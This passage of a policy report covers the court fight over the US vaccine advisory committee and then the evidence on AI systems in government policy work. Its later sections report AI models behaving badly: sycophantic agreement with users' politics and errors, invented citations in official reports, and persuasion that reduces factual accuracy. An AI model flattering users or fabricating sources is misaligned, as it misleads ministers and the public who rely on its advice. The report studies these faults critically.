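The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Murphy ruled that the January cut was probably unlawful, because Congress had given the committee a role in setting the schedule. He also ruled that the new committee probably broke the fair-balance rule.

The government had argued that the CDC's power to advise the states left a court nothing to review. When Murphy asked whether a judge could review a CDC policy of sponsoring "measles lunches", where people would go to catch the disease, the government's lawyer said no.

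To decide whether the committee was fairly balanced, Murphy asked whether its members could do its job, and did not try to count opinions for and against vaccines. Even on a generous reading, only six of the fifteen members seemed to have meaningful experience with vaccines, and those six included two recent appointees whose qualifications he assumed for the sake of the ruling. The other nine included a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and an emergency doctor, who might be distinguished in their own fields but had shown no relevant expertise.

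Murphy used the government's own documents as the standard. The committee's charter listed the kinds of vaccine expertise that members needed, and its membership balance plan described how to find such members. Choosing members had historically taken about two years and involved wide advertising and a review of each applicant. Kennedy had been in office for less than four months when the first replacements arrived. The government did not explain why it abandoned the usual process, and it offered little evidence of the new members' expertise beyond the short biographies on the committee's website.

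This approach makes fair balance easier to enforce, because a judge can check members' careers more easily than their opinions. But a committee whose members are all qualified can still lean one way, and Kennedy's supporters could say that vaccine experts are bound to favour vaccines. Murphy did not need to decide whether Kennedy had improperly influenced the committee, so the independence rule remains largely untested in this case.

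It also makes the charter very important, and the health department writes it. The government had already dropped the general requirement for balance plans in December 2025. In April 2026, three weeks after the ruling, the department widened eligibility to fields such as biostatistics and toxicology, according to HealthDay's *HHS Updates Vaccine Panel Requirements After Judge's Decision* (2026). Those fields are relevant to vaccine safety, so the change is defensible on its own.

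A second rewrite of the charter in June moved the committee's focus beyond vaccines to other ways of preventing disease. The department said this clarified the committee's role and preserved its mission. Richard Hughes, the pediatricians' lawyer, called the new charter "just an attempt to make things look better on paper". An agency that can't justify its choice of members can try changing the committee's stated function, if courts judge balance by that function.

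### An order that left two members

Murphy suspended the appointments of thirteen of the fifteen members, their votes, and the January cut. This left the committee without a quorum, and it has not met since the ruling.

The government's lawyers Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, objected that the judge had "stayed the committee out of existence". They had asked the court to suspend only as many appointments as were needed to restore balance. Judge Murphy refused because he would then have been choosing the committee by veto, and choosing it was the department's job. His reason was respectable, but the remedy did more to stop the committee's work than suspending a few members would have.

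The disruption to the committee caused harm. According to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), former CDC director Rochelle Walensky told a medical conference that the committee could not consider extra measles vaccination during an outbreak or update its advice on seasonal vaccines. Many states also tie pharmacists' authority to give vaccines to the federal schedule.

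The American Academy of Pediatrics replied that the government could restore a lawful committee "at any time" (quoted in Drug Topics, *HHS Claims ACIP Cannot Meet for Flu Season*, 2026). The order did not forbid new appointments. Matthew Zorn told the appeals court on 6 October that the court might block those too (Raymond, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, 2026). The department could have reduced that risk by recruiting recognised vaccine experts, so it shares responsibility for the long gap. It is accepting nominations until 31 December 2026.

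The government's appeal concerns only the thirteen appointments, so winning it would not reinstate the suspended votes or January cut.

Some of the appeal judges doubted the order. David Barron, the chief judge, said the order did not explain why the law allowed a court to block the appointees, and that it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address". The government argues more broadly that an appointment has no legal effect by itself, so nobody can sue until the CDC adopts a recommendation. If the court agrees, opponents could still challenge an unbalanced committee's recommendations, but challenging the committee itself would be much harder.

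Medical societies have published their own vaccine schedules, and some states have begun to follow them. This is shadow advice, like that of Independent SAGE, and it gives doctors another source of guidance. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called it "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one". But the societies can't decide which vaccines the federal programme for poorer children will buy.

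The administration has also acted without the committee. In August 2026 Trump signed an order recommending fewer vaccines for most children and longer gaps between them (Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*). That week Kennedy was seeking members for a second vaccine committee, which had last met in 2024, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026).

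### The Energy Department's climate group

In April 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, formed a new group instead of using an existing committee. He chose five researchers who had challenged the scientific consensus on climate change and asked them to review the science. The department did not announce the group, which met in private. The group's report disputed the Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare.

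The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued, arguing that the department had evaded the Advisory Committee Act. Emails that came out in the case show that the department's own reviewers had called parts of the report "misleading" and "factually incorrect" before it was published. Scientific American reports that a court ruled for the two groups in January 2026.

A minister is entitled to hear from dissenting scientists, and five people who disagree with the consensus might notice something others have missed. The Act would have let Wright appoint them, provided he also appointed scientists who could challenge them and opened the meetings to the public. The lawsuit established this only after the report had come out. But the lawsuit also made the internal criticisms public, which probably did more than the ruling to help readers judge the report.

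### How a committee's authority passes to its replacements

When Nixon abolished his science committee in 1973, its authority ended. The vaccine committee's authority passed to Kennedy's appointees because the laws on insurance and Medicaid name the committee rather than its members. Once adopted by the CDC, the new members' votes had the same legal force as their predecessors' votes.

Wolinetz thinks the administration is using its rebuilt committees "to certify policy actions" it already wants. Primack and von Hippel called this legitimising, and it works better with an established committee than with a new one. For example, few parents know who sits on the vaccine committee, and many will judge its advice by the reputation that earlier members earned.

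This replacement was at least easy to see. Kennedy announced it in a newspaper, the new members' biographies were public, and the medical groups could show a judge how the committee had changed. A government could replace an AI adviser's judgement much less visibly, by changing the system's instructions or supplier while keeping its name.

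## AI systems in policy work since 2023: uses, tests and errors

Officials now use AI systems to search for evidence, summarise it and draft documents. Some ministers also ask public chatbots questions, and two governments have announced formal posts for AI systems. Most of the good evidence is about tools for staff, and most of the tests used models that are now well out of date.

### Ministers with chatbots

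In March 2025 *New Scientist* used a freedom-of-information request to obtain the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked which podcasts to appear on, what "antimatter" meant, and why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI. The last was a policy question for his own department, whose officials could draw on evidence that a public chatbot had never seen. The government said that ChatGPT did not replace officials' advice.

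That August the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he quite often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion, including what others had done and whether the government should do the complete opposite. Critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT, and Kristersson's office said that he didn't enter sensitive information. Asking for the opposite case is a sensible use of a chatbot, but voters can't see the answers or tell whether they affected his decisions. Public accounts from two politicians also don't show how many others use chatbots without saying so.

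### Tools for officials and staff

Staff tools are much better documented. Langdale (2024), writing for Britain's trade department, described Redbox as a way to summarise "documents the length of a bookshelf". By early 2025 Redbox had more than 1,000 users in two departments, according to the Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*. British officials also had Consult, which groups the public's responses to consultations, and Parlex, which helps them plan a bill's passage through Parliament. The government says Consult works a thousand times faster than human analysts, but that figure doesn't measure how accurately it groups the responses.

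Such tools can also change what ministers hear from officials. A minister can ask Redbox about an unfamiliar subject instead of waiting for a briefing. The Institute for Government thinks this could help ministers challenge their officials, or could leave ministers attached to superficial talking points.

Britain's largest trial gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants and found that each could save nearly two weeks a year, according to a summary by APO, an Australian policy library. The users estimated their own time savings. A smaller trial at the business department found no robust evidence that saving time had made people more productive.

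AI has since moved closer to the advice itself. In June 2025 Thomas taught the methods at a workshop for the Cabinet Office, the prime minister's office and the Treasury (*Using AI tools for searching, classifying, extracting and synthesizing research*, 2025). Two months later *Transforming Rapid Evidence Assessments with Artificial Intelligence* (Lamond, Iliescu and Pawelek, 2025) described the trade department's work on using AI for evidence reviews. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has tried a model that fills in its science policy survey from government documents. In a six-country pilot, the model's answers largely matched those of human respondents, but the humans were still better at explaining the context (*From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses*, 2026).

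The US Congress was more cautious at first. In March 2024 administrators in the House of Representatives barred staff from using Copilot because it might send House data to outside servers. In September 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson announced that the House would start offering members and staff a version of Copilot.

### Announced appointments

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National AI System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. It would analyse decisions immediately and give technical advice. On paper this is the closest any government has come to formally appointing an AI adviser. But the announcement didn't make clear what an "advisory member" would be, which could be anything from a chatbot on a screen to a source of analysis that ministers must respond to.

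Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, wanted an AI system called Diella to decide who won public contracts, which would make it a decision-maker instead of an adviser. In September 2025 he presented it as a minister that would keep corruption out of those contracts. Diella had started that year as an assistant on the government's website for public services. The decree behind the appointment made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a person still answers for it.

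In July 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, appointed Patrick Vallance to chair a new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, reports directly to Burnham. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads the Taskforce and attends cabinet. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) names Ollie Ilott as its senior official. The Taskforce directs the government's AI strategy and encourages public bodies to adopt AI, but it is not itself an AI system that advises policymakers.

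The office that houses the Taskforce has also taken over the AI Security Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced models, so one office now both promotes AI and studies its risks. This is a milder version of the conflict Britain addressed after mad cow disease by taking food safety away from the ministry that also helped farmers.

### Finding and summarising evidence

In a 2023 *Nature* commentary, Chris Tyler, a former head of the British Parliament's science office, and eight colleagues proposed using AI for evidence synthesis and policy briefs. They wanted safeguards and continued human involvement.

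In 2023, Haman and Školník tested ChatGPT on a literature review and found that two-thirds of the papers it listed did not exist. They firmly recommended against using it for research. Two years later they repeated the test with Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web before answering. It was very effective at finding real and influential papers, so they reversed their advice. Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*, cite the two tests to warn that findings on AI quickly go out of date.

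Between January and March 2024, two junior researchers at the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government, separately reviewed the evidence on how new technology affects growth and productivity. One worked without AI, and the other used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and two search tools. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports the hours each researcher spent.

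| Phase | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | 23 | 16 |
| Choosing studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The researcher who used AI saved 40 hours on searching, analysis and writing, but took about 13 hours longer to choose studies and revise. The government departments that commissioned the work thought the AI-assisted first draft was weaker, though the finished reviews were similar in quality.

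The two reviews used 20 and 22 studies, and only four appeared in both. Egan and colleagues judged both lists credible. They attributed the difference partly to the search tools and partly to the researchers' judgement, but with only one person doing each review, they couldn't separate the two causes. Two people without AI might have disagreed almost as much. The researcher with AI also started from a longlist of 35 studies, compared with 77 for the other, so the AI-assisted review may have missed more without anyone noticing.

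The Foreign Office commissioned a longer trial, which ran from October 2024 to April 2025. Researchers tried three tools, including a chatbot built on models such as GPT-4, on 19 evidence products that took between one and twenty days of research. Avis and colleagues found the tools promising in the early stages but of limited use for complex questions with several parts. Their findings came from the researchers' own forms, polls and workshops, so the trial is better evidence of the researchers' opinions of the tools than of the tools' accuracy.

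The Australian Academy of Science's *Is Australian science ready for AI?* (2025) cites a 2024 evaluation for Britain's Government Office for Science to support the view that AI could speed up advice. The academy still thought the tools could not weigh information as well as a human expert.

### Writing the brief

Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025), in *Sci2Pol*, tested brief-writing more systematically. They gave 13 models 18 tasks, drawn from some existing test questions and from 85 scientific papers whose authors had also published policy briefs about them. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1.

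On the writing tasks, Grok 3 did best with 87 out of 100, and a small Llama model did worst with 66. On checking claims against the evidence, 12 of the 13 models scored between 82 and 86, so they got about one answer in six wrong. In individual briefs, Wu and colleagues found omitted results, invented numbers and causes, language too technical for policymakers, and vague recommendations.

The overall scores are harder to interpret. Grok 3 averaged only 77, partly because the test included tasks that ministers are unlikely to request, such as putting shuffled sentences back in order. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the written work. Training one model on 639 extra examples raised its average above GPT-4o's, but the gain came from summarising, and its score for writing briefs fell from 85 to 82.

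Each brief in this test also covered a single paper. A minister who wants to reduce nitrate pollution needs someone to weigh dozens of papers that may disagree, and a model that writes good briefs on single papers could still do that badly.

In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) tested six newer models, including two versions of GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. They gave each model descriptions of 15 proposed changes to Romanian law and asked it five times for the likely official justification of each one. Another AI model scored the answers against the real justifications on a five-point scale.

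The GPT-5 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 4.6 for overall closeness, while three Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4. Claude scored lower on factual accuracy, at 4.1, because it tended to make the right kind of argument but cite invented article numbers or wrong dates. Those mistakes are especially a problem in a legal brief, because a reader who recognises a competent argument has less reason to check the details.

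The models did best on changes that put European Union directives into Romanian law, which follow a standard pattern. They did worst on proposals with local political motives, such as one to fund a particular religious institution. Lucau and Voicu conclude that the models' ignorance of local context is a bigger risk to legislators than a stable political slant, but they didn't design their scores to measure slant.

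The test measured how well a model could guess a government's official justification. Such a justification is advocacy, so a perfect match would have given legislators the sponsor's case but no information on whether it was sound. The AI judge also graded generously, never giving less than three out of five, and tended to score longer answers higher.

In China, Ke, Zhou and Zhao removed the recommendations from ten papers on social security and asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to write new ones, which experts compared with the originals (*Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, 2025). The models were good at systematic policy design but weaker at balancing the interests of different groups and controlling costs. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model, beat GPT-4o on every measure, which again suggests that local knowledge matters, although the two models differ in other ways.

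Readers may not notice much difference between AI and human writing. In *Evaluating the efficacy and role of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policy making*, Breisinger (2023) registered an experiment on whether policymakers and analysts in poorer countries rate AI-written policy notes differently from researchers' own, and whether disclosing the use of AI matters. The team later compared research blogs written by people and by ChatGPT in 11 countries. Readers rated the AI versions slightly lower, but the difference was only weakly significant. These ratings are a poor check on accuracy because the readers hadn't necessarily studied the research.

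### False citations in government reports

In May 2025 a commission chaired by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published a report on children's health with more than 500 citations. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that seven of the cited sources did not seem to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as an author of one, said she had not written it. The *Washington Post* then found that some of the report's links contained a tag left by OpenAI's software. The White House blamed "formatting issues", and the government corrected the report without naming anyone responsible.

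Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, a law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report credited one of his colleagues with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside the colleague's field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and refunded the last instalment of its fee.

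Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem with a health staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, which cost nearly C$1.6 million. In November 2025, a local news site found at least four false citations in the plan. Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations and stood by its recommendations.

The White House, the Australian department and Deloitte in Canada all said that the errors did not affect the substance. They may have been right, but if a recommendation stays the same after its evidence turns out not to exist, that evidence probably wasn't the reason for it. Primack and von Hippel would have recognised this as legitimising, with papers used in place of scientific advisers.

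*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists five government cases of fake citations as of June 2026. *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (Crosscheck, 2026) reports that a federal judge found nonexistent citations behind the US health department's teen pregnancy policy, where the law required evidence.

In the children's health report and both Deloitte cases, outsiders found the problem after publication. This suggests that basic checking beforehand would have caught it, since looking up a title takes about a minute. Because false citations are so easy to check, they are probably overrepresented among known AI errors. Exaggerated claims about a real paper's findings are much harder to catch, because someone has to read the paper.

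Checking that a source exists is also becoming a less reliable safeguard. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented references. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. An AI adviser that retrieves only real papers can still repeat a false reference from one of them, much as the climate panel's glacier date passed from one report to the next.

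Consultants also make these mistakes in their own publications. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) describes another large firm's report, which was full of invented material.

### Is accuracy still the main limit?

Accuracy was clearly the main problem in 2023, when most of the papers ChatGPT offered might not exist. It seems much less likely to be the main problem in late 2026 for a brief on a well-studied subject, if the system can search for sources and a person checks them. The newest models Lucau and Voicu tested, GPT-5 versions and a small Claude model, did fairly well, and developers have since released considerably stronger ones. Accuracy probably remains the main limit where little has been written about a subject, as with some of the Romanian proposals.

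However, a study in *Royal Society Open Science* found that newer models overgeneralised more than older ones when summarising scientific papers, for example by turning "the treatment helped these patients" into "the treatment works". Asking for accuracy made the problem worse. The study compared 4,900 AI summaries with summaries by people, and Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings* reports that some chatbots were nearly five times as likely as people to overgeneralise. Current models came out after the study and may have improved, but its results are a good reason to test them instead of assuming that they have.

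A brief can also leave out important points without making any false statement, and an official who reads only that brief may not notice the omission. Tech Policy Press describes a test in which several models received the same policy document and a detailed checklist. ChatGPT and Claude found the document's cybersecurity safeguards and audit requirements, while Grok treated it mainly as a document about export controls and missed both.

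The sociologist Harry Collins argued in 2002 that expertise is something people really have. *Large language models eroding science understanding*, his 2026 paper with Grote and colleagues, argues that a language model usually gives the mainstream scientific answer because mainstream science dominates what people write online, whereas a scientist knows which papers to ignore. If this is right, an AI adviser will be least reliable where the volume of writing is a bad guide to its quality. Systems that search and reason before answering may handle this better than a plain chatbot, but finding more papers doesn't by itself solve the problem.

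Some useful knowledge isn't written down. The Institute for Government gives the example of a policy to make hospitals more efficient, which requires knowing how staff get around the existing rules. A model trained on every published study of hospitals may still lack this information, which an official who has worked in a hospital might have.

For most routine briefs, then, the main limit now is probably judgement about which evidence to include and how much weight to give it. Nesta, a British innovation charity, encountered this problem with Policy Atlas, its tool for finding evidence on policies. Nesta warns that fluent summaries can make weak or mixed evidence look more certain than it is. It first tried having an AI model judge the strength of evidence, then built a more explicit system that classifies and scores the evidence and displays the result. A fluent summary gives officials no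 particular reason to ask how strong the studies were, but an official who knows the subject can see a low score and disagree with it.

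## Slant, sycophancy and hidden value judgements in AI advice

A brief whose citations are all real can still favour one party, agree too readily with the minister who asked for it, or contain a hidden value judgement. Critics have accused human advisers of all three faults, and AI models have versions of each. Most tests of the models so far have used invented users or members of the public, so they are only indirect evidence of how models would advise ministers.

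### Three ways to measure slant

A *political slant* is a consistent lean towards one party's positions. Researchers usually look for it by giving models political questionnaires written for people. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six leaned left on all three. On the most partisan questions from American opinion surveys, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 75–82% of the time.

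The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned left. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, while Google's were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

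*Paired prompts* test whether a model gives both sides equal help. The tester makes the same request from opposing political positions, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy, and compares the responses. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, and Anthropic's own two models scored 95% and 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%.

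Anthropic tested its own products against competitors' and used one of its own models as the grader. It checked some of the grades with GPT-5, which agreed 92% of the time. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the prompt asked. The test also covered mainly American politics and only single replies to short prompts.

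OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar test. It uses about 500 questions, some neutral and some emotionally charged, and an AI grader checks the answers for five kinds of bias. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed any political bias, but that figure covers all replies, including those about recipes and computer code, so it doesn't show how often its political answers are biased. The test also excluded web search, which is a serious gap for government because much of a brief's slant could come from the documents the system retrieves.

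### Why the methods disagree

People rated the models from Elon Musk's xAI as the second most left-leaning among those of the eight companies, yet xAI's Grok 4 came close to the top of Anthropic's paired-prompt test. The two tests may have covered different versions of Grok, but even if they covered the same one, both results could be right. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still lean left when someone asks what it thinks. Paired prompts are the better guide for a minister who wants several options written up, while the questionnaires seem closer to what happens when a minister asks, "Should we do this?"

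A model's answers to a political questionnaire may be a poor guide to how it would vote on real proposals. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models generally agreed most with parties on the left. Barmettler then gave leading models the government's summaries of 48 real referendum proposals and asked them to vote. Five of the eight models in the main analysis agreed most with a centrist party, Die Mitte. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted, although eight models are too few to rule out a link.

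GPT-5.4's votes matched the Swiss public's on 47 of the 48 proposals, perhaps partly because most of the results were probably public before its training ended. Grok voted yes only three times, and it rejected progressive and conservative proposals at about the same rate. A minister might notice a lean towards one party sooner than a general preference for the status quo.

Small changes to a test also alter the result. Mistral's model cast the same vote in all four of Switzerland's national languages only half the time. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that wording, language and answer format could all move a model's position on the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, 2026) found that a model's position on questionnaires did not significantly predict its mistakes in detecting political bias in text.

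The record of human advisers therefore only partly predicts slant in AI models. Most models lean left by default, as conservatives said the Office of Technology Assessment did, but their lean varies with who is asking, and it varies much more from task to task than a person's politics usually would.

### Models that adjust to the user's party

Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models 500 partisan survey questions with and without the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Without it, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70–77% of the questions. With it, the figure fell to 14–43%, and all six models ended up closer to Republicans. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the figure rose to 85–93%. This change was smaller, probably because the models had little room to move further left.

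Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models what answer the user wanted to hear, without saying who the user was. The models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time, and usually guessed that the user was a researcher or a pollster. Part of the left-wing slant in models' questionnaire answers may therefore be *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear.

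Models in this experiment might have misread "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to play that role. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gave models short biographies of the user, which are harder to misread this way, and the answers still moved towards the user's politics. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberals and answers to conservatives was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6. Race, gender, age and education made little difference. The test did not include Anthropic's or OpenAI's strongest model.

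There is much less evidence on whether the user's office affects the answer. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bleick and others, in which models gave politically congruent answers to invented German voters and politicians. That doesn't show whether a minister gets more agreement than a voter with the same opinions. Törnberg and Schimmel also tested users who claimed to work for the Heritage Foundation or for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The answers shifted in the same directions as they did for party identities, but by less. Naming an employer can apparently affect the answer when it reveals the user's politics, as a minister's office usually does.

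### How training rewards agreement

To reward the outputs that people prefer, developers commonly use a *reward model*, a program that scores answers by predicting which ones people would choose. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the language model learns to agree. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how this works mathematically. In an idealised version of the training, each possible answer's new probability is proportional to

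old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is how strongly the training favours high scores.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false statement 20% of the time before this training. If agreeing scores one point more than correcting and β is 1, the weight on agreement rises from 0.2 to 0.2 × 2.72, or about 0.54, while the weight on correction stays at 0.8. The model now agrees 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.8), or about 40%, of the time. If β is 2, it agrees 65% of the time. If correcting scores one point more instead, agreement falls to about 8% when β is 1. The same training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which answer scores higher. It has no effect on a model that never agreed with the error before training.

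Shapira and colleagues checked real reward models by giving them 64 answers that endorsed a user's error and 64 that corrected it. For roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers endorsing the error scored higher on average.

Researchers at Meta doubt that people's preferences fully explain sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between answers. People did tend to choose the more agreeable answer, but the gap was only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and it was often largest when the user was right. The collections also differed. When users made mistaken moral claims, people in one collection favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while people in another slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

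These findings are compatible, because training can amplify a small preference. The second finding also suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy by carefully choosing the people they ask and what those people judge.

Sycophancy can also come from AI judges, which developers increasingly use in place of people. The Meta team had an AI model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness. Although nobody had asked for sycophancy, the rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause this problem and trained a small model on each. In all 20 cases, rewarding the value produced more misplaced agreement than rewarding its opposite, by about 3 percentage points on average.

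### How often models give in

The same team wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement from models when they shouldn't agree, and tested 14 models on them. The rate of misplaced agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Because this was a stress test, ordinary conversations would probably produce lower rates. The range is more informative than the individual rates, because it shows that some developers have nearly eliminated the problem on this test and others have not.

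Bhattacharjee and colleagues also varied how open to disagreement the user seemed. On average, the models wrongly agreed with 14% of messages from the most open users and 34% of those from the least open. Adding a short profile of the user raised the rate by another 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21 for GPT-4o Mini. Many chatbots now remember facts about their users, so a minister's chatbot could have a profile like this even if the minister never wrote one.

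Human advisers behaved similarly. Lee DuBridge publicly supported the supersonic transport after opposing it in private, and British modellers were slow to study lockdown because they weren't sure ministers would accept it. Ministers who visibly dislike disagreement have trouble getting honest advice from people, and would have the same trouble with many AI models. The record of human advisers seems to predict sycophancy in AI better than it predicts slant or hidden value judgements.

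The cause is different, however. DuBridge had a job and a president's trust to lose. A model's sycophancy comes mostly from its training, so retraining might reduce it, but protection from dismissal would not. Developers have some reason to retrain their models, since users can dislike obvious flattery. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

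Sycophancy is also easier to detect in a model than in a human adviser such as DuBridge, who knew which president he was advising. An official can ask the model the same question twice, once as a supporter of a policy and once as an opponent, and compare the answers.

A human adviser's reputation also limits how far their advice can vary from one minister to another, because ministers may compare what they were told. Two ministers in a coalition could privately ask the same AI model about a tax, each receive support for their own party's position, and both tell the cabinet that they had checked their position with the model.

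### Value judgements inside a summary

A brief can contain a value judgement that looks like a technical finding. Suppose a minister asks whether lower speed limits would prevent serious injuries, and the policy is worth its cost only if it prevents at least 10% of them. Of ten studies (the figures are invented), four strong ones find an average reduction of 5%, and six weaker ones find an average of 20%.

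- *Choice of studies.* A brief that averages all ten studies reports a 14% reduction, which favours the policy. A brief that uses only the strong ones reports 5%, which doesn't.
- *Thresholds.* Suppose the strong studies are consistent with anything from a 1% increase in injuries to an 11% reduction. By the usual statistical standard, the brief can report "no significant effect".
- *Wording.* The same result could also appear as "probably a small reduction", which sounds much more encouraging.

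Each of these versions is defensible, and none contains a false statement. A human adviser has to make the same choices, so this fault carries over almost completely from human advice to AI advice. But a minister can ask a human adviser who made the choice and why. In an AI system, the choice may have come from the training data, the grading rules, the retrieved documents or the wording of the request, and perhaps nobody made it deliberately.

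The evidence on this fault is less direct than the evidence on sycophancy, but some of the slant tests are relevant. OpenAI lists "asymmetric coverage", meaning emphasising one side or omitting another, among the three most common forms of bias in its models. Harrison describes an answer from one of Alibaba's models that said the United States should abolish the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or whether the penalty deters crime, so a reader could agree with every sentence without learning the main arguments on the other side.

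The official who writes the request can introduce a value judgement too. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked models pairs of policy questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven models with publicly available weights, and in 4.2% for three commercial ones. In the multiple-choice version, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in less than 1%. Building an assumption into the question, for example that immigration puts pressure on public services, usually had a larger effect than changing the terms. A department that asks loaded questions may therefore receive analysis that repeats its own assumptions.

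Whether this counts as stealth advocacy depends on the operator's intent. A company or government that instructs a model to favour a policy while sounding neutral is engaged in stealth advocacy in Pielke's full sense, and the slant could reach every user of the system at once. If nobody chose the slant, nobody is advocating anything, but the minister is still misled.

### What persuasive models do to people

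A slanted adviser does little harm if people ignore it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether they do, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again.

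With only a basic instruction to be persuasive, the models moved opinions by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. Instructing them to provide facts and evidence raised that to 10.6 points, more than any other strategy, including storytelling and moral appeals. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. A month after participants' conversations with GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect remained.

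Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The most persuasive models provided the most information. GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that falsehoods aren't necessarily more convincing. One likely explanation for the lower accuracy is that a model told to keep producing supporting facts runs short of true ones. A brief with more facts may therefore be less accurate.

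Models can also affect how people want to vote. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. The conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements typically do. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect might differ in a real campaign.

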